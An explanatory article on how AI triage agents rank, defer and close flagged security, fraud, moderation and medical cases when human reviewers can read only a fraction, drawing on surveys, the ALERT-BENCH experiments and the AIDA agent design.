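# How AI agents should triage flagged cases when human reviewers cannot see them all

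## Why some flagged cases never reach a person

Triage means sorting cases by how much they need attention. In computer security, banking, online moderation and medicine, it starts with a detector, which is a rule or program that monitors activity and marks items that may need action. Each marked item is a flagged case, which security staff call an alert. A reviewer is a person who examines flagged cases and decides what to do about them. Detectors usually flag far more cases than reviewers can read, because the people who set them up prefer false alarms to missed attacks. Many organizations therefore use a triage agent, an AI system that investigates flagged cases and decides which to escalate, or send to a reviewer. Automatic closure ends a case without any person having looked at it.

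### One case from flag to outcome

Suppose a company's web server rejects forty malformed requests from a single address within a minute. This triggers a detection rule for repeated errors, and an alert enters the queue with the time, server name and address. Those details aren't enough to tell whether somebody is guessing the names of hidden directories on the site, a common early step in a break-in, or the company's own security scanner is running its weekly scan.

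In a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks, a first-line analyst would now search the surrounding logs. A triage agent does much the same. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built from four days of recorded network activity, in which an agent starts with one alert and has to find the other evidence itself. It can fetch other alerts from the same machine, follow an address or user name through the security records, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert. An escalated alert goes to an analyst, who may pass it to more senior colleagues. If they find an attack, they block the address and find out what else the intruder touched; otherwise they record a false alarm. A dismissed alert may get no further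 review, in which case any attack behind it continues.

Software could close alerts before there were agents. *AACT*, one of the systems that *CORTEX* (2025) reviews, imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. An agent also has some choice over what to look up next. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older monitoring, which checks alerts against fixed thresholds, with agents that pull logs and compare activity across systems when a first signal warrants it.

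Other fields handle flagged cases the same way. In a bank, software flags transfers that look like money laundering, and an investigator decides whether to report them to the authorities. On an online platform, users and classifiers flag posts, and a moderator decides whether to remove them. In a hospital, monitoring software flags patients who may be getting worse, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to step in.

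### How much goes unread

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two-thirds of security operations center teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, and that in many organizations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The paper bases both figures on a 2025 survey of these centers by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The figures should be treated with some caution. SANS discloses that a vendor, TandemTrace, sponsored the paper, and the survey's published report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), gives neither figure in its text, so both rest on Fuchs's account.

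Three companies that sell AI tools to security teams released their own survey figures in 2026. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents a survey for Prophet Security, Kohgadai's employer. CIO Dive reports a survey that the Ponemon Institute ran for Crogl, and TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) covers one by Vectra AI.

| Vendor behind the survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
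|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security | 250 | about 100 (median), close to 1,000 (mean) | 22% (median), 28% (mean) |
| Crogl | 649 | 4,330 (average) | 63% |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 (average) | 63% |

Averaging these numbers would be misleading because a median of 100 alerts a day and an average above 4,000 probably describe different kinds of organization, or different ways of counting an alert. The wording differs too. Vectra AI's figure is for alerts that remain "unaddressed", which does not necessarily mean unread. The Prophet Security figures are self-reported, as Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) points out, and all three vendors have something to gain from a large gap. Still, even the lowest figure in the table leaves more than one alert in five uninvestigated, and 60% of Kohgadai's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated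 later proved to be material, meaning that it risked data exposure, downtime or business disruption.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines an uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which no analyst has made a decision. A team that instead counts an agent's verdict as an investigation could report a rate of zero while its staff read the same number of alerts as before.

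Simple arithmetic shows the shortage. In Fuchs's example, an organization receives 4,500 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to review. That is 750 hours of work, or nearly 94 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. According to Crowley's 2025 report, a typical team has ten full-time staff. If they only reviewed alerts, they could handle 480 a day at ten minutes each. At 45 minutes each, close to the median time for a thorough investigation in Kohgadai's survey, they could handle about 107. Review capacity, the amount of casework that reviewers can handle in a period, therefore depends on both the number of reviewers and how thoroughly they investigate each case.

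### Ten thousand cases and five hundred reviews

In an invented example, an organization's detectors flag 10,000 cases a day. Of these, 100 are true cases, meaning they are what the detectors were looking for, and the other 9,900 are harmless. Reviewers can read 500 cases a day, which is roughly what a team of ten could do at ten minutes per case.

Suppose first that the organization closes nothing and lets unread cases wait. The queue grows by 9,500 a day. After 30 days it holds 285,000 cases, about 2,850 of them true, and clearing it would take 570 days even if no new cases arrived. Reviewers who take the oldest first have read 15,000 cases, which covers the first day and half of the second. Reviewers who take the newest first never get back to the rest. Leaving cases in the queue is therefore also a choice about which cases nobody reads, based only on when they arrived, though it may feel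 more cautious than closing them. Reading a true case too late can also amount to missing it. Kohgadai cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders need 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine they enter.

Suppose the reviewers draw their 500 cases at random. One case in a hundred is true, so they find about 5 true cases a day and miss about 95.

Reviewers find more true cases when a ranking puts those cases near the top. Suppose a triage agent scores all 10,000 cases, and 80 of the 100 true ones rank in the top 450. Reviewers who read those 450 find 80 true cases, sixteen times as many as they would expect to find in 500 cases chosen at random, and they have 50 reviews left. The organization uses these for an audit sample, drawn at random from the cases due to be closed, to learn what the ranking misses. The other 9,500 cases are closed without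 human review.

| | True cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person because of rank | 80 | 370 | 450 |
| Due to be closed | 20 | 9,530 | 9,550 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of this table.

- Recall is the share of all true cases that reach a person: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the missed share, also known as the false-negative rate. (The audit sample might catch one more true case every ten days or so, too few to change the figure.)
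- The closure rate is the share of flagged cases that the agent closes automatically. With the 50 audited cases taken out, it is 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%.
- Closure accuracy is the share of closed cases that really were harmless. Here it is 9,530 out of 9,550, or 99.8%. Statisticians call it negative predictive value.
- The base rate is the share of flagged cases that are true: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

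Closure accuracy is a poor measure of triage when nearly every case in the queue is harmless, because nearly every closure is then correct, no matter who or what makes it. If the reviewers had picked their 500 cases at random and closed the rest, 9,405 of the 9,500 closures would have been correct, or 99%. If the organization had closed all 10,000 cases unread, closure accuracy would still have been 99%, but recall would have been zero.

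Another weakness of the closure rate is that an agent can raise it by dismissing real attacks, as experiments by Tsegai and colleagues show. They ran five common ways of organizing an agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The one with the highest closure rate investigated each alert three separate times and took a majority vote. It sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts and dismissed 54.2% of the attacks. Even if all of the roughly 106 alerts it sent had been attacks, it would have missed more than half of the 225. Tsegai and colleagues also tested their own design, which sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts and missed 3.1% of attacks. All of these runs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the miss rates are weak evidence of what current models can do, but any model that sends analysts fewer alerts than there are attacks will miss some.

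How hard triage is depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are true. In the example, a classifier that catches all 100 true cases and wrongly escalates only 5% of the harmless ones would still send reviewers 595 cases, 495 of them false alarms, which is already more than the team can handle. Ndichu and colleagues trace this problem to Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare true cases are. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), which the vendor Rapid7 sponsored, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detection, up from 64% a year earlier.

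The share of security alerts that come from real attacks can be far below 1%. The best measurement is in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, university researchers with access to a working SOC. They analyzed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and could tie only 0.01% of them to true attacks. Another 27% were failed attack attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule worked as written but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A vendor's analysis of its customers' alerts, which The Hacker News published as *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), found a similarly low rate for a newer source: 0.02% of the alerts set off by employees' AI tools were real attacks. Those alerts were only 0.43% of the total, but the vendor reported that they grew 685% between February and June 2026.

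At Yang and colleagues' rate, the invented organization would have one true case a day among its 10,000. But their count works out to roughly 11,500 alerts for the 11 successful attacks known from those years. A single attack can therefore set off many alerts, and a team that misses most of them may still catch the attack through one.

### How cases drop out of view

A suppressed case is any case that no person sees. Suppression is most visible when an agent closes cases automatically, because somebody had to switch the agent on. Cases can also be suppressed in ways that look like routine maintenance.

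Many teams set a score or severity level below which no case goes to a reviewer. A high cutoff keeps the queue short, but reviewers don't see the true cases below it. The vendor Intezer examined more than 25 million alerts in *Alert fatigue is costing you* and found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labeled low-severity or informational. On endpoints, such as laptops and servers, the figure was nearly 2%. A team that reads only alerts rated medium or higher would miss these incidents unless something else revealed them.

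A numerical cap limits how many cases a detector may raise or a queue may hold, regardless of what the cases contain. U.S. Bank, for example, capped the alerts from its anti-money-laundering software to match its staffing. A cap does no harm on a quiet day, but during a large attack it cuts off the extra cases the attack produces.

Merging treats similar cases as one. If a single faulty server sets off 300 identical alerts, nobody gains from reading all 300. Grouping related alerts can also reveal an attack that no single alert would show. But if the matching is too loose, a reviewer might open one alert from the group, see the faulty server and close the whole group, including an alert caused by an intruder on the same machine.

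Cases can also expire. If the invented organization deleted every case older than seven days, its queue would stay below 70,000 cases, which looks better than 285,000. But reviewers would still read 500 cases a day, and about 9,500 a day would be deleted unread.

With automatic closure, a system at least decides the case, though not always on its merits. Meta, for example, has automatically closed some user reports that its reviewers did not get to. Security teams remain wary of letting a system make that decision. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57% require a person to review every verdict before closure, and no respondent lets AI act entirely unsupervised. When a person reviews every verdict, the agent still saves investigation time, but the team can close only as many cases as people can check.

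The hardest cases to trace are those that a detector never raises. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who write blanket suppression rules or skim by severity. Forty percent of Kohgadai's respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate the cases it flagged. Turning off a useless rule is good maintenance, but turning off a rule that finds true cases can raise recorded recall even as the team catches fewer of them. Suppose the invented organization turns off a rule that flags 2,000 cases a day, 10 of them true. The detectors now flag 90 true cases a day instead of 100. If reviewers find 75 of them, recorded recall rises from 80% to 83%, but the team catches 75 true cases a day instead of 80.

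## Ranking cases for limited human review

In the hypothetical organization that can review 500 of its 10,000 daily cases, a good ranking raised the number of true cases found from about 5 to 80. But that count doesn't reflect how much harm each case does or how long it takes to review. A stolen gift card counts as much as a stolen customer database, and one may take ten minutes to check while the other takes two hours.

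### What an hour of review is worth

If nobody reviews a case, the expected loss is the chance that the case is true times the loss that a true case would cause. A review removes only part of that loss, because the reviewer may misjudge the case or reach it after the money has gone. The value of a review is therefore:

chance the case is true × loss if it is missed × chance that review prevents the loss

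Reviewers' time is limited, so the last step is to divide this value by the time the review takes. If a reviewer spends an hour on cases worth $2,000 an hour while cases worth $5,000 an hour go unread, swapping them gains $3,000. Once no such swap is left, the reviewers are working on the cases with the highest value per hour.

Here are three invented cases. Review prevents the loss 90% of the time in each.

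| Case | Chance true | Loss if missed | Review time | Value of review | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $10,000 | 60 minutes | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| B | 1% | $1 million | 120 minutes | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| C | 60% | $2,000 | 10 minutes | $1,080 | $6,480 |

The right order is C, B, A. Ranking by probability gives C, A, B, which puts the possible million-dollar loss last. Ranking by size of loss gives B, A, C, which leaves a likely fraud waiting three hours for a ten-minute check. C comes first, even though reviewing it prevents the smallest expected loss, because the reviewer could do six such reviews in an hour.

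Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use almost the same formula to decide which answers from AI assistants a person should check before users see them. To calculate an answer's review value, they multiply the risk that it is wrong by the severity of the error and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, then divide by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room in the queue for 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both filled nearly the whole queue with wrong answers, though risk alone caught slightly fewer. However, a reviewer using the available evidence could correct only about 43 of the wrong answers in the risk-ranked queue, compared with about 102 in the value-ranked queue.

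No human reviewers took part in that experiment. Park and colleagues assigned severity and correctability by type of error and gave every review the same cost, so the result supports the formula but doesn't show that anyone can estimate its inputs well. When they distorted the correctability figures at random by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value ranking still won in 84% of trials. Answers that overstated the scope of their evidence are hard to correct, and in the main test run the ranking selected none of them for review.

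Sorting by value per hour is also only a shortcut when cases can't be split. A reviewer with exactly two hours who follows this rule would review C, skip B because it no longer fits, and then review A, for a total of $2,880. Reviewing B alone would have been worth $9,000. Park and colleagues note that finding the best set of whole cases is a knapsack problem, which means fitting the most value into a limited space. The shortcut falls short of the best total by at most the value of the first case that doesn't fit. This rarely matters for a team with eighty hours of review a day, but someone working alone should check whether one large case is worth more than several small ones.

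### Probabilities that can stand multiplication

The rule multiplies a probability by a loss, so the probability must be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases that score 20% turn out to be true. Ranking by probability alone requires only that likelier cases get higher scores.

Suppose the agent gives case B a 1% chance of being true when the correct figure is 0.1%. The order by probability stays the same, but B's real value is $450 an hour, well below A's. B should rank ahead of A only if its chance of being true is above 0.4%. Telling 0.4% from 1% takes a lot of evidence, because even 1,000 reviewed cases like B would include only about 4 true cases at the lower rate and about 10 at the higher.

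Language models are often overconfident. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six general-purpose models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were more confident than they were accurate. They were open models, mostly from 2024, so the size of the error may not hold for current systems. Hu also tested a correction called temperature scaling, which is easy to apply and works on any model that produces a probability. It divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a single number, which the developer fits on cases with known answers. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the models' verdicts or the order of their confidence. The correction therefore doesn't affect a ranking by probability, but it can change a ranking by value because it alters the ratio between two cases' probabilities.

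An average calibration figure can hide serious failures. Of the five models that Hu ranked, the one with the smallest calibration error missed 54% of the harmful items. The benchmark was also very unlike most review queues, because half of its items were harmful. A score of 90% on such a set means odds of nine to one that a case is harmful. In a queue where only one case in a hundred is harmful, the same score means odds of one to eleven, or a chance of about 8%, assuming that harmful and harmless cases each look the same in both places. An organization therefore has to calibrate its agent on reviewed cases from its own queue, and should do so before it chooses a cutoff, as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also advises.

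### Deadlines, linked cases and harms without a price

The rule does not yet account for deadlines. Suppose a reviewer has a little over three hours, enough for all three cases. In the order C, B, A, the review of A starts after 130 minutes. If A is a payment that nobody can reverse after 90 minutes, that review comes too late. In the order C, A, B, the reviewer reaches all three in time, provided B can wait another hour. So when cases have deadlines, the agent should compare how much would be lost if each one waited for the next free reviewer.

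The cμ rule is a classic way to rank cases in queueing theory. It multiplies the harm from each hour of waiting (the "holding cost") by the number of such cases a reviewer can finish in an hour, and takes the highest result first. The rule requires knowing the harm from waiting. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that on a social platform this harm depends on how many people will see a harmful post, which is uncertain while the post is waiting and doesn't grow in the regular way that earlier versions of the rule assume.

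An agent that judges linked cases one at a time can make two opposite errors. The first is underrating weak signals. Suppose one case in a hundred is true, and a certain kind of alert is five times as common in true cases as in harmless ones. One such alert raises the chance that a case is true to about 5%. Three different alerts of that strength on the same machine raise it to about 56% if they are independent, but an agent that scores them separately gives each case only about 5%. Often the alerts aren't independent, and then 56% is too high.

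The second error is to count one loss many times. If a single intrusion produces ten alerts like case B, the rule assigns $9,000 to each and allocates twenty hours to reviewing them, for an apparent value of $90,000. But only $9,000 can be saved, and the first review saves most of it. Scoring the group as one case fixes both errors, provided the score uses the combined evidence, a single loss and the time needed to investigate the whole group.

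Some harms should stay out of the formula. No sensible dollar figure exists for a child in danger or a patient struggling to breathe. The size of a purely financial loss can also mislead. Losing $500 may hurt a pensioner more than losing $50,000 hurts a large company, yet the rule would rank the company's case far higher. An organization can handle such harms with mandatory review, which sends every case in a class to a person whatever its score. If the class is too large, the organization can reserve a fixed number of review places for it each day. Reserved places also help with cases that are hard to correct, like the overstated answers that never reached the top of Park and colleagues' queue.

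Membership of a mandatory class should depend on the kind of harm or on the detection rule that raised the case, not on the agent's own estimate of the probability. Otherwise the agent's mistakes can remove cases that the class exists to protect. An AI system can still help by moving urgent items to the front of the queue. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes this for severe or emerging threats, provided that the system finds most of them and that a set minimum share of the items it moves belong there, so that false alarms don't fill the front of the queue.

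A mandatory class takes review time from other cases. Managers can calculate what this costs without putting a dollar value on the harm the class is meant to prevent. Suppose the class adds 60 cases a day at ten minutes each, and reviewing the lowest-ranked cases that would otherwise be reviewed prevents $300 in losses an hour. The class then takes ten hours a day and displaces reviews that would have prevented at least $3,000 in losses.

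Review can also be mandatory for purely statistical reasons. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) always inspect any type of alert that harmless activity never triggers, and divide only the remaining budget among the other types.

### Learning to defer

In the three invented cases, review had a fixed 90% chance of preventing the loss. In practice, that chance varies by case and reviewer, and on some cases a person does no better than the agent. Learning to defer accounts for this by training a system to choose between its own decision and a person's.

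The older approach sends people the cases the model is least confident about. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* why this can waste reviewers' time. Suppose that on one kind of case the model is right 50% of the time and a person 55%, while on another kind the model is right 80% of the time and a person 99%. The model is less confident on the first kind, but human review raises accuracy there by only 5 percentage points, compared with 19 on the second.

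In its original form, learning to defer trains the system to minimize a total cost over past cases:

sum of (1 − s) × model's error + s × (person's error + fixed charge)

Here s is 1 if the system passes the case to a person and 0 if it decides alone. The fixed penalty discourages needless deferral, but it doesn't limit deferrals to the number people can review in a working day. Leitão and colleagues point out that if one fraud analyst is better than the model and all the other analysts on every kind of case, the method assigns that analyst every case. When capacity is limited, the best analyst should get only the cases where the others are most likely to be wrong.

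*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves the form of the best policy for assigning tasks when each person or model can take only a set share of them. The policy subtracts a penalty, which economists call a shadow price, from each person's or model's expected accuracy on a task, then assigns the task to whoever has the highest result. The penalties are set so that everyone's workload matches their capacity. With one person and one model, the person gets the tasks where their expected accuracy exceeds the model's by the most.

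The value-per-hour rule also has a shadow price, which is an hourly charge for reviewer time. If reviewers have 130 minutes for the three invented cases, C and B use all of it. Any charge between $1,800 and $4,500 an hour gives the same result, because B is worth the time at that rate and A isn't. An agent given this charge can decide on each case as it arrives, without sorting the day's queue first.

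Wu and colleagues' method learns each reviewer's strengths as it assigns cases, and raises the penalty for assigning more to anyone who is getting more than their share. It beat random assignment on several kinds of task, including some with real human annotations. But it receives the correct answer after every decision, which a triage agent usually doesn't because nobody checks closed cases.

Earlier tests of deferral under capacity limits relied on simulated reviewers. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset of bank account applications with the decisions of 50 synthetic fraud analysts, whose accuracy and biases vary. It limits each analyst's workload in every batch of cases, and some analysts are absent from some batches. The study covered 300 test scenarios. The simplest method automatically declined the highest-scoring applications, assigned the next ones to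 analysts at random until the analysts reached their limits, and accepted the rest. With the full mix of analysts, it beat two methods that tried to predict which analyst would err on which case, probably because the training data held too few examples of analysts catching or missing a fraud. When the pool contained only analysts with simpler habits, one of the predictive methods usually performed best.

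DeCCaF, a later method from the same research group, did better. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) train one model to assess each case and another to predict each analyst's chance of being right. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once without exceeding anyone's workload limit. In tests with nine synthetic analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though in one of the six scenarios it was no better than random assignment. Nine-tenths of the alerts in these tests went to people, so the results show how to divide work among reviewers but are less informative for a team that can read only one case in twenty.

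Newer work replaces the fixed limit with a more realistic queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, say platforms usually use a fixed threshold to send posts to review, and study what happens when congestion delays the reviewers' answers. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) present a model in which the best threshold depends on the backlog. The system sends a case to an expert only if the expected loss from deciding it wrongly exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it causes for later cases. A mildly doubtful case is therefore worth sending when the queue is empty, but only a very doubtful one is when the queue is long.

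Saketos and colleagues also deal with the missing answers that Wu and colleagues assume away. Their system learns whether it was right only on the cases it sends to an expert. If it gets the first few cases of some kind right by luck, it may stop sending that kind and never collect the evidence that would correct its overconfidence. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it keeps sending poorly understood kinds of case to experts until it has enough answers. They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that the expert is always right, which human reviewers aren't. But any triage agent that learns from its reviewers faces the same problem, which is a reason to keep reviewing some cases of every kind.

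Other papers model reviewers who change over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy change with the number of cases they have already handled, and sets a minimum and maximum workload. In the hardest test in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), experts come and go while their accuracy drifts between perfect and random guessing. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) instead reduces the expert answers needed for training to below 40% of the usual number, but doesn't limit how many cases reviewers get afterwards.

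There is little evidence from security teams. Ndichu and colleagues list one 2025 system, L2DHF, that applies learning to defer to the ordering of alerts and reportedly cut deferrals by 37%. Its feedback came from benchmark data instead of working analysts, and they add that L2DHF used a nonstandard measure of accuracy and did not disclose its baselines. For now, a team with few records of its reviewers' mistakes is probably better off using a calibrated score, a penalty for reviewers' time and random assignment of cases among qualified staff.

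### Cases the system cannot score

A case with a 50% score needs different treatment from a case with no usable score, though the two may look equally uncertain. A 50% score means the agent has seen many similar cases and about half were true. If it has seen nothing similar, it has no probability to put into the formula. If the software then records the missing score as zero, the case drops to the bottom of the ranking and closes.

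The alerts that a triage system leaves unscored can include many true ones. DeepCase groups sequences of alerts and applies analysts' earlier verdicts to new sequences that resemble a known group. It leaves an alert unscored if it lacks confidence or finds no group close enough. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, ran DeepCase on public data from simulated networks under attack. Of 127,152 alerts in a test set, it left 8,558 unscored on average, and 6,389 of those, about three in four, were true. DeepCase's recall was 93.2% when the unscored alerts were excluded, but 67.0% when they were counted as missed.

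Turcotte and colleagues tested DeepCase against their own system on data from staged attacks, so the 75% figure won't carry over to other queues. But the pattern plausibly arises because most harmless activity is routine and resembles activity the system has already processed, while a new attack may not.

Unscored cases therefore need their own queue. Reviewers can start with a random sample from it and use the share of true cases in the sample as the probability that each remaining case is true. If that share is near 75%, most of these cases will outrank nearly all scored cases. Reviewing them may also take less work than their number suggests. In the same test, 6,725 of the unscored alerts fell into 99 new groups, and reading ten sequences from each group would take 990 reviews. Each of those reviews also gives the system an example of a new kind of case, a benefit that the value-per-hour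 formula leaves out.

### Opponents who learn the cutoff

Money launderers, spammers and intruders watch what gets through. If an organization always reviews some kinds of case and never reviews others, they can learn by trial and error which kinds go unreviewed and switch to those. A ranking that was accurate on last year's cases may then fail because people have changed their behavior in response to it.

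Choosing which cases to review at random can reduce losses when attackers adapt to the reviewers' rule. Suppose an attacker can choose between two kinds of fraud, one worth $10,000 and the other $4,000, and reviewers can check only one kind each day. If they always check the larger kind, the attacker switches to the smaller and takes $4,000 every time. If they instead choose at random each day, checking the larger kind 71% of the time and the smaller 29%, either fraud brings the attacker about $2,860 on average. The attacker then gains nothing by switching, and the organization loses less than under the fixed rule. This works even if the attacker knows the percentages, as long as they don't know which kind the reviewers will check that day.

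Tong and colleagues apply this idea to security alerts. Their simulated attacker knows the defender's policy and every past inspection, but not the next one. A program works out the best attack against the current policy, then the best inspection policy against that attack, and repeats until neither side gains much by changing. The resulting policy sets a probability of inspecting each type of alert and adjusts these probabilities as alerts come in. They tested the policy with Suricata, a widely used open-source intrusion detector, on recorded traffic from a small test network. It did 50% better than spreading inspections evenly over alert types, and even the even spread did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities. In a second test, on credit card fraud, losses were typically at least 25% lower than under the alternatives.

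Both tests were simulations, and the defender needed to know which attacks were possible and which alerts they would raise. In the intrusion test, misjudging the attacker's resources worsened the result by only about 5%. The policy also still outperformed the alternatives there when the attacker followed a simple fixed plan, so its advantage didn't depend on facing an unusually clever opponent.

Random review can also deter misuse. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models employees who might misuse a database and who weigh the gain against the chance and consequences of getting caught. Some of them decide against it if the chance of getting caught is high enough.

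An organization can combine the value-per-hour ranking with randomness by reviewing the top cases every day and filling the remaining places with a weighted random draw from the cases below the cutoff, giving higher-value cases better odds. The draw has to be large enough to deter attackers. In the invented organization, the audit sample is 50 of the 9,550 cases due for closure, so a reviewer would see about one in 190 attempts by an attacker who stays below the cutoff. That may be enough to measure what the ranking misses, but it will hardly deter anyone. A hospital has less need for a large draw because kidney failure doesn't adapt to its cutoff. It can give any places it doesn't need for auditing to the next patients in the ranking.

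## What an agent should establish before closing a case

A ranking determines which cases people read. For every other case, the agent has to decide whether it knows enough to close the case as harmless. The most detailed evidence on how agents get this wrong comes from a test environment called ALERT-BENCH. Tsegai and colleagues used it to run five common agent designs on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from a staged four-day attack.

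All five designs used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, but they organized the investigation differently.

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in a single pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and chooses each one in light of the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticizes its own verdict and revises it.
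- Chain-of-Verification investigates, writes itself some checking questions, answers them and then revises its verdict.

Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 70.2%. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one design, so the tools were good enough to detect most of these attacks. But an organization that ran all five designs and escalated every alert that any of them did would have sent analysts 342 alerts, 27% of the total, and still missed 26 attack alerts.

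### When an empty search is evidence

The agents usually dismissed an attack when their searches came back empty. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty search can be good evidence that a case is harmless. How good depends on how likely the search was to find something if the case were true:

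odds after the search = odds before × (share of true cases where the search is empty ÷ share of harmless cases where it is empty)

Case B from the previous section had a 1% chance of a million-dollar loss, and it deserved review ahead of case A only if that chance was above 0.4%. If a search finds further traces in 90% of real attacks and 10% of harmless cases, an empty result lowers the chance that B is a real attack to about 0.1%, and the agent can reasonably close it. If the search finds traces in only 20% of real attacks, an empty result leaves the chance at about 0.9%, and B should still go to a reviewer.

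In ALERT-BENCH, an empty search result was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five designs, agents found no records and dismissed the alert in 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (19%) and 937 of 5,110 investigations of harmless alerts (18%). These counts leave out the few alerts that agents escalated after finding nothing. About 82% of the closures that followed an empty search were correct, which is about what closing alerts at random would have achieved, because 82% of the alerts in the sample were harmless.

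Longer searching didn't help, because it often produced more empty results. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty searches. On the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt escalated a similar number, 85. ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records more often.

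### Second looks and thin investigations

Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. With Self-Refine, the agent reversed 95 of its verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. With Chain-of-Verification, it reversed 157, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132.

The two designs erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine mostly shifted toward escalating alerts, and the number of harmless alerts it sent to analysts rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reversed correct escalations, so the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent retrieved no new records and changed its conclusion after rereading the same evidence and its own earlier reasoning.

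The agents also investigated no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. They should have, because an analyst can correct a wrong escalation within minutes, while a wrong dismissal may never come to light. The number of searches before a dismissal ranged from 0.86 to 1.25 times the number before an escalation. Four of the five designs found less before dismissing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Attacks may explain some of that gap because they leave more records to find, so it doesn't prove that the agents gave up early. But none of the designs required a fuller investigation before closing an alert.

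### How AIDA decides

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, short for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis, to correct these failures. It splits the work among four components that share a log. They can add entries to the log but can't change or delete them.

1. The Strategist, a language model, chooses up to five searches. The Executor, which is ordinary software with no language model, runs them and records whether each one returned records, returned nothing or failed.
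2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the log entries that support it. If it has used all five searches, it must commit on the evidence it has.
3. The Adversary, a language model working in a separate context, sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal, or that some specific missing evidence could change it.
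4. The Judge, a third language model role, weighs the proposal and the objection against the log. It either gives the final verdict or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a maximum of three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss an alert if evidence explains the activity as harmless or shows that the alert's own contents include no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or unusual behavior, but not merely because it found no related threats elsewhere.

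In one example, a user's mail account had seven successful logins in three minutes from one address inside the company. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together for a person to have typed them. The Adversary objected that the log contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge closed the alert, which turned out to be harmless.

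AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). Only 12 of the 230 alerts it sent to analysts were harmless, so the stricter standard for dismissal added very little work. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, the reverse of the usual pattern. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about $0.11, compared with less than $0.02 for Direct-Prompt. At that rate, the invented organization's 10,000 daily cases would cost about $1,100.

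If AIDA's error rates carried over to that organization, AIDA would escalate 97 of the 100 true cases and about 116 harmless ones, well within the reviewers' capacity of 500 cases. There are several reasons to doubt that the rates would carry over.

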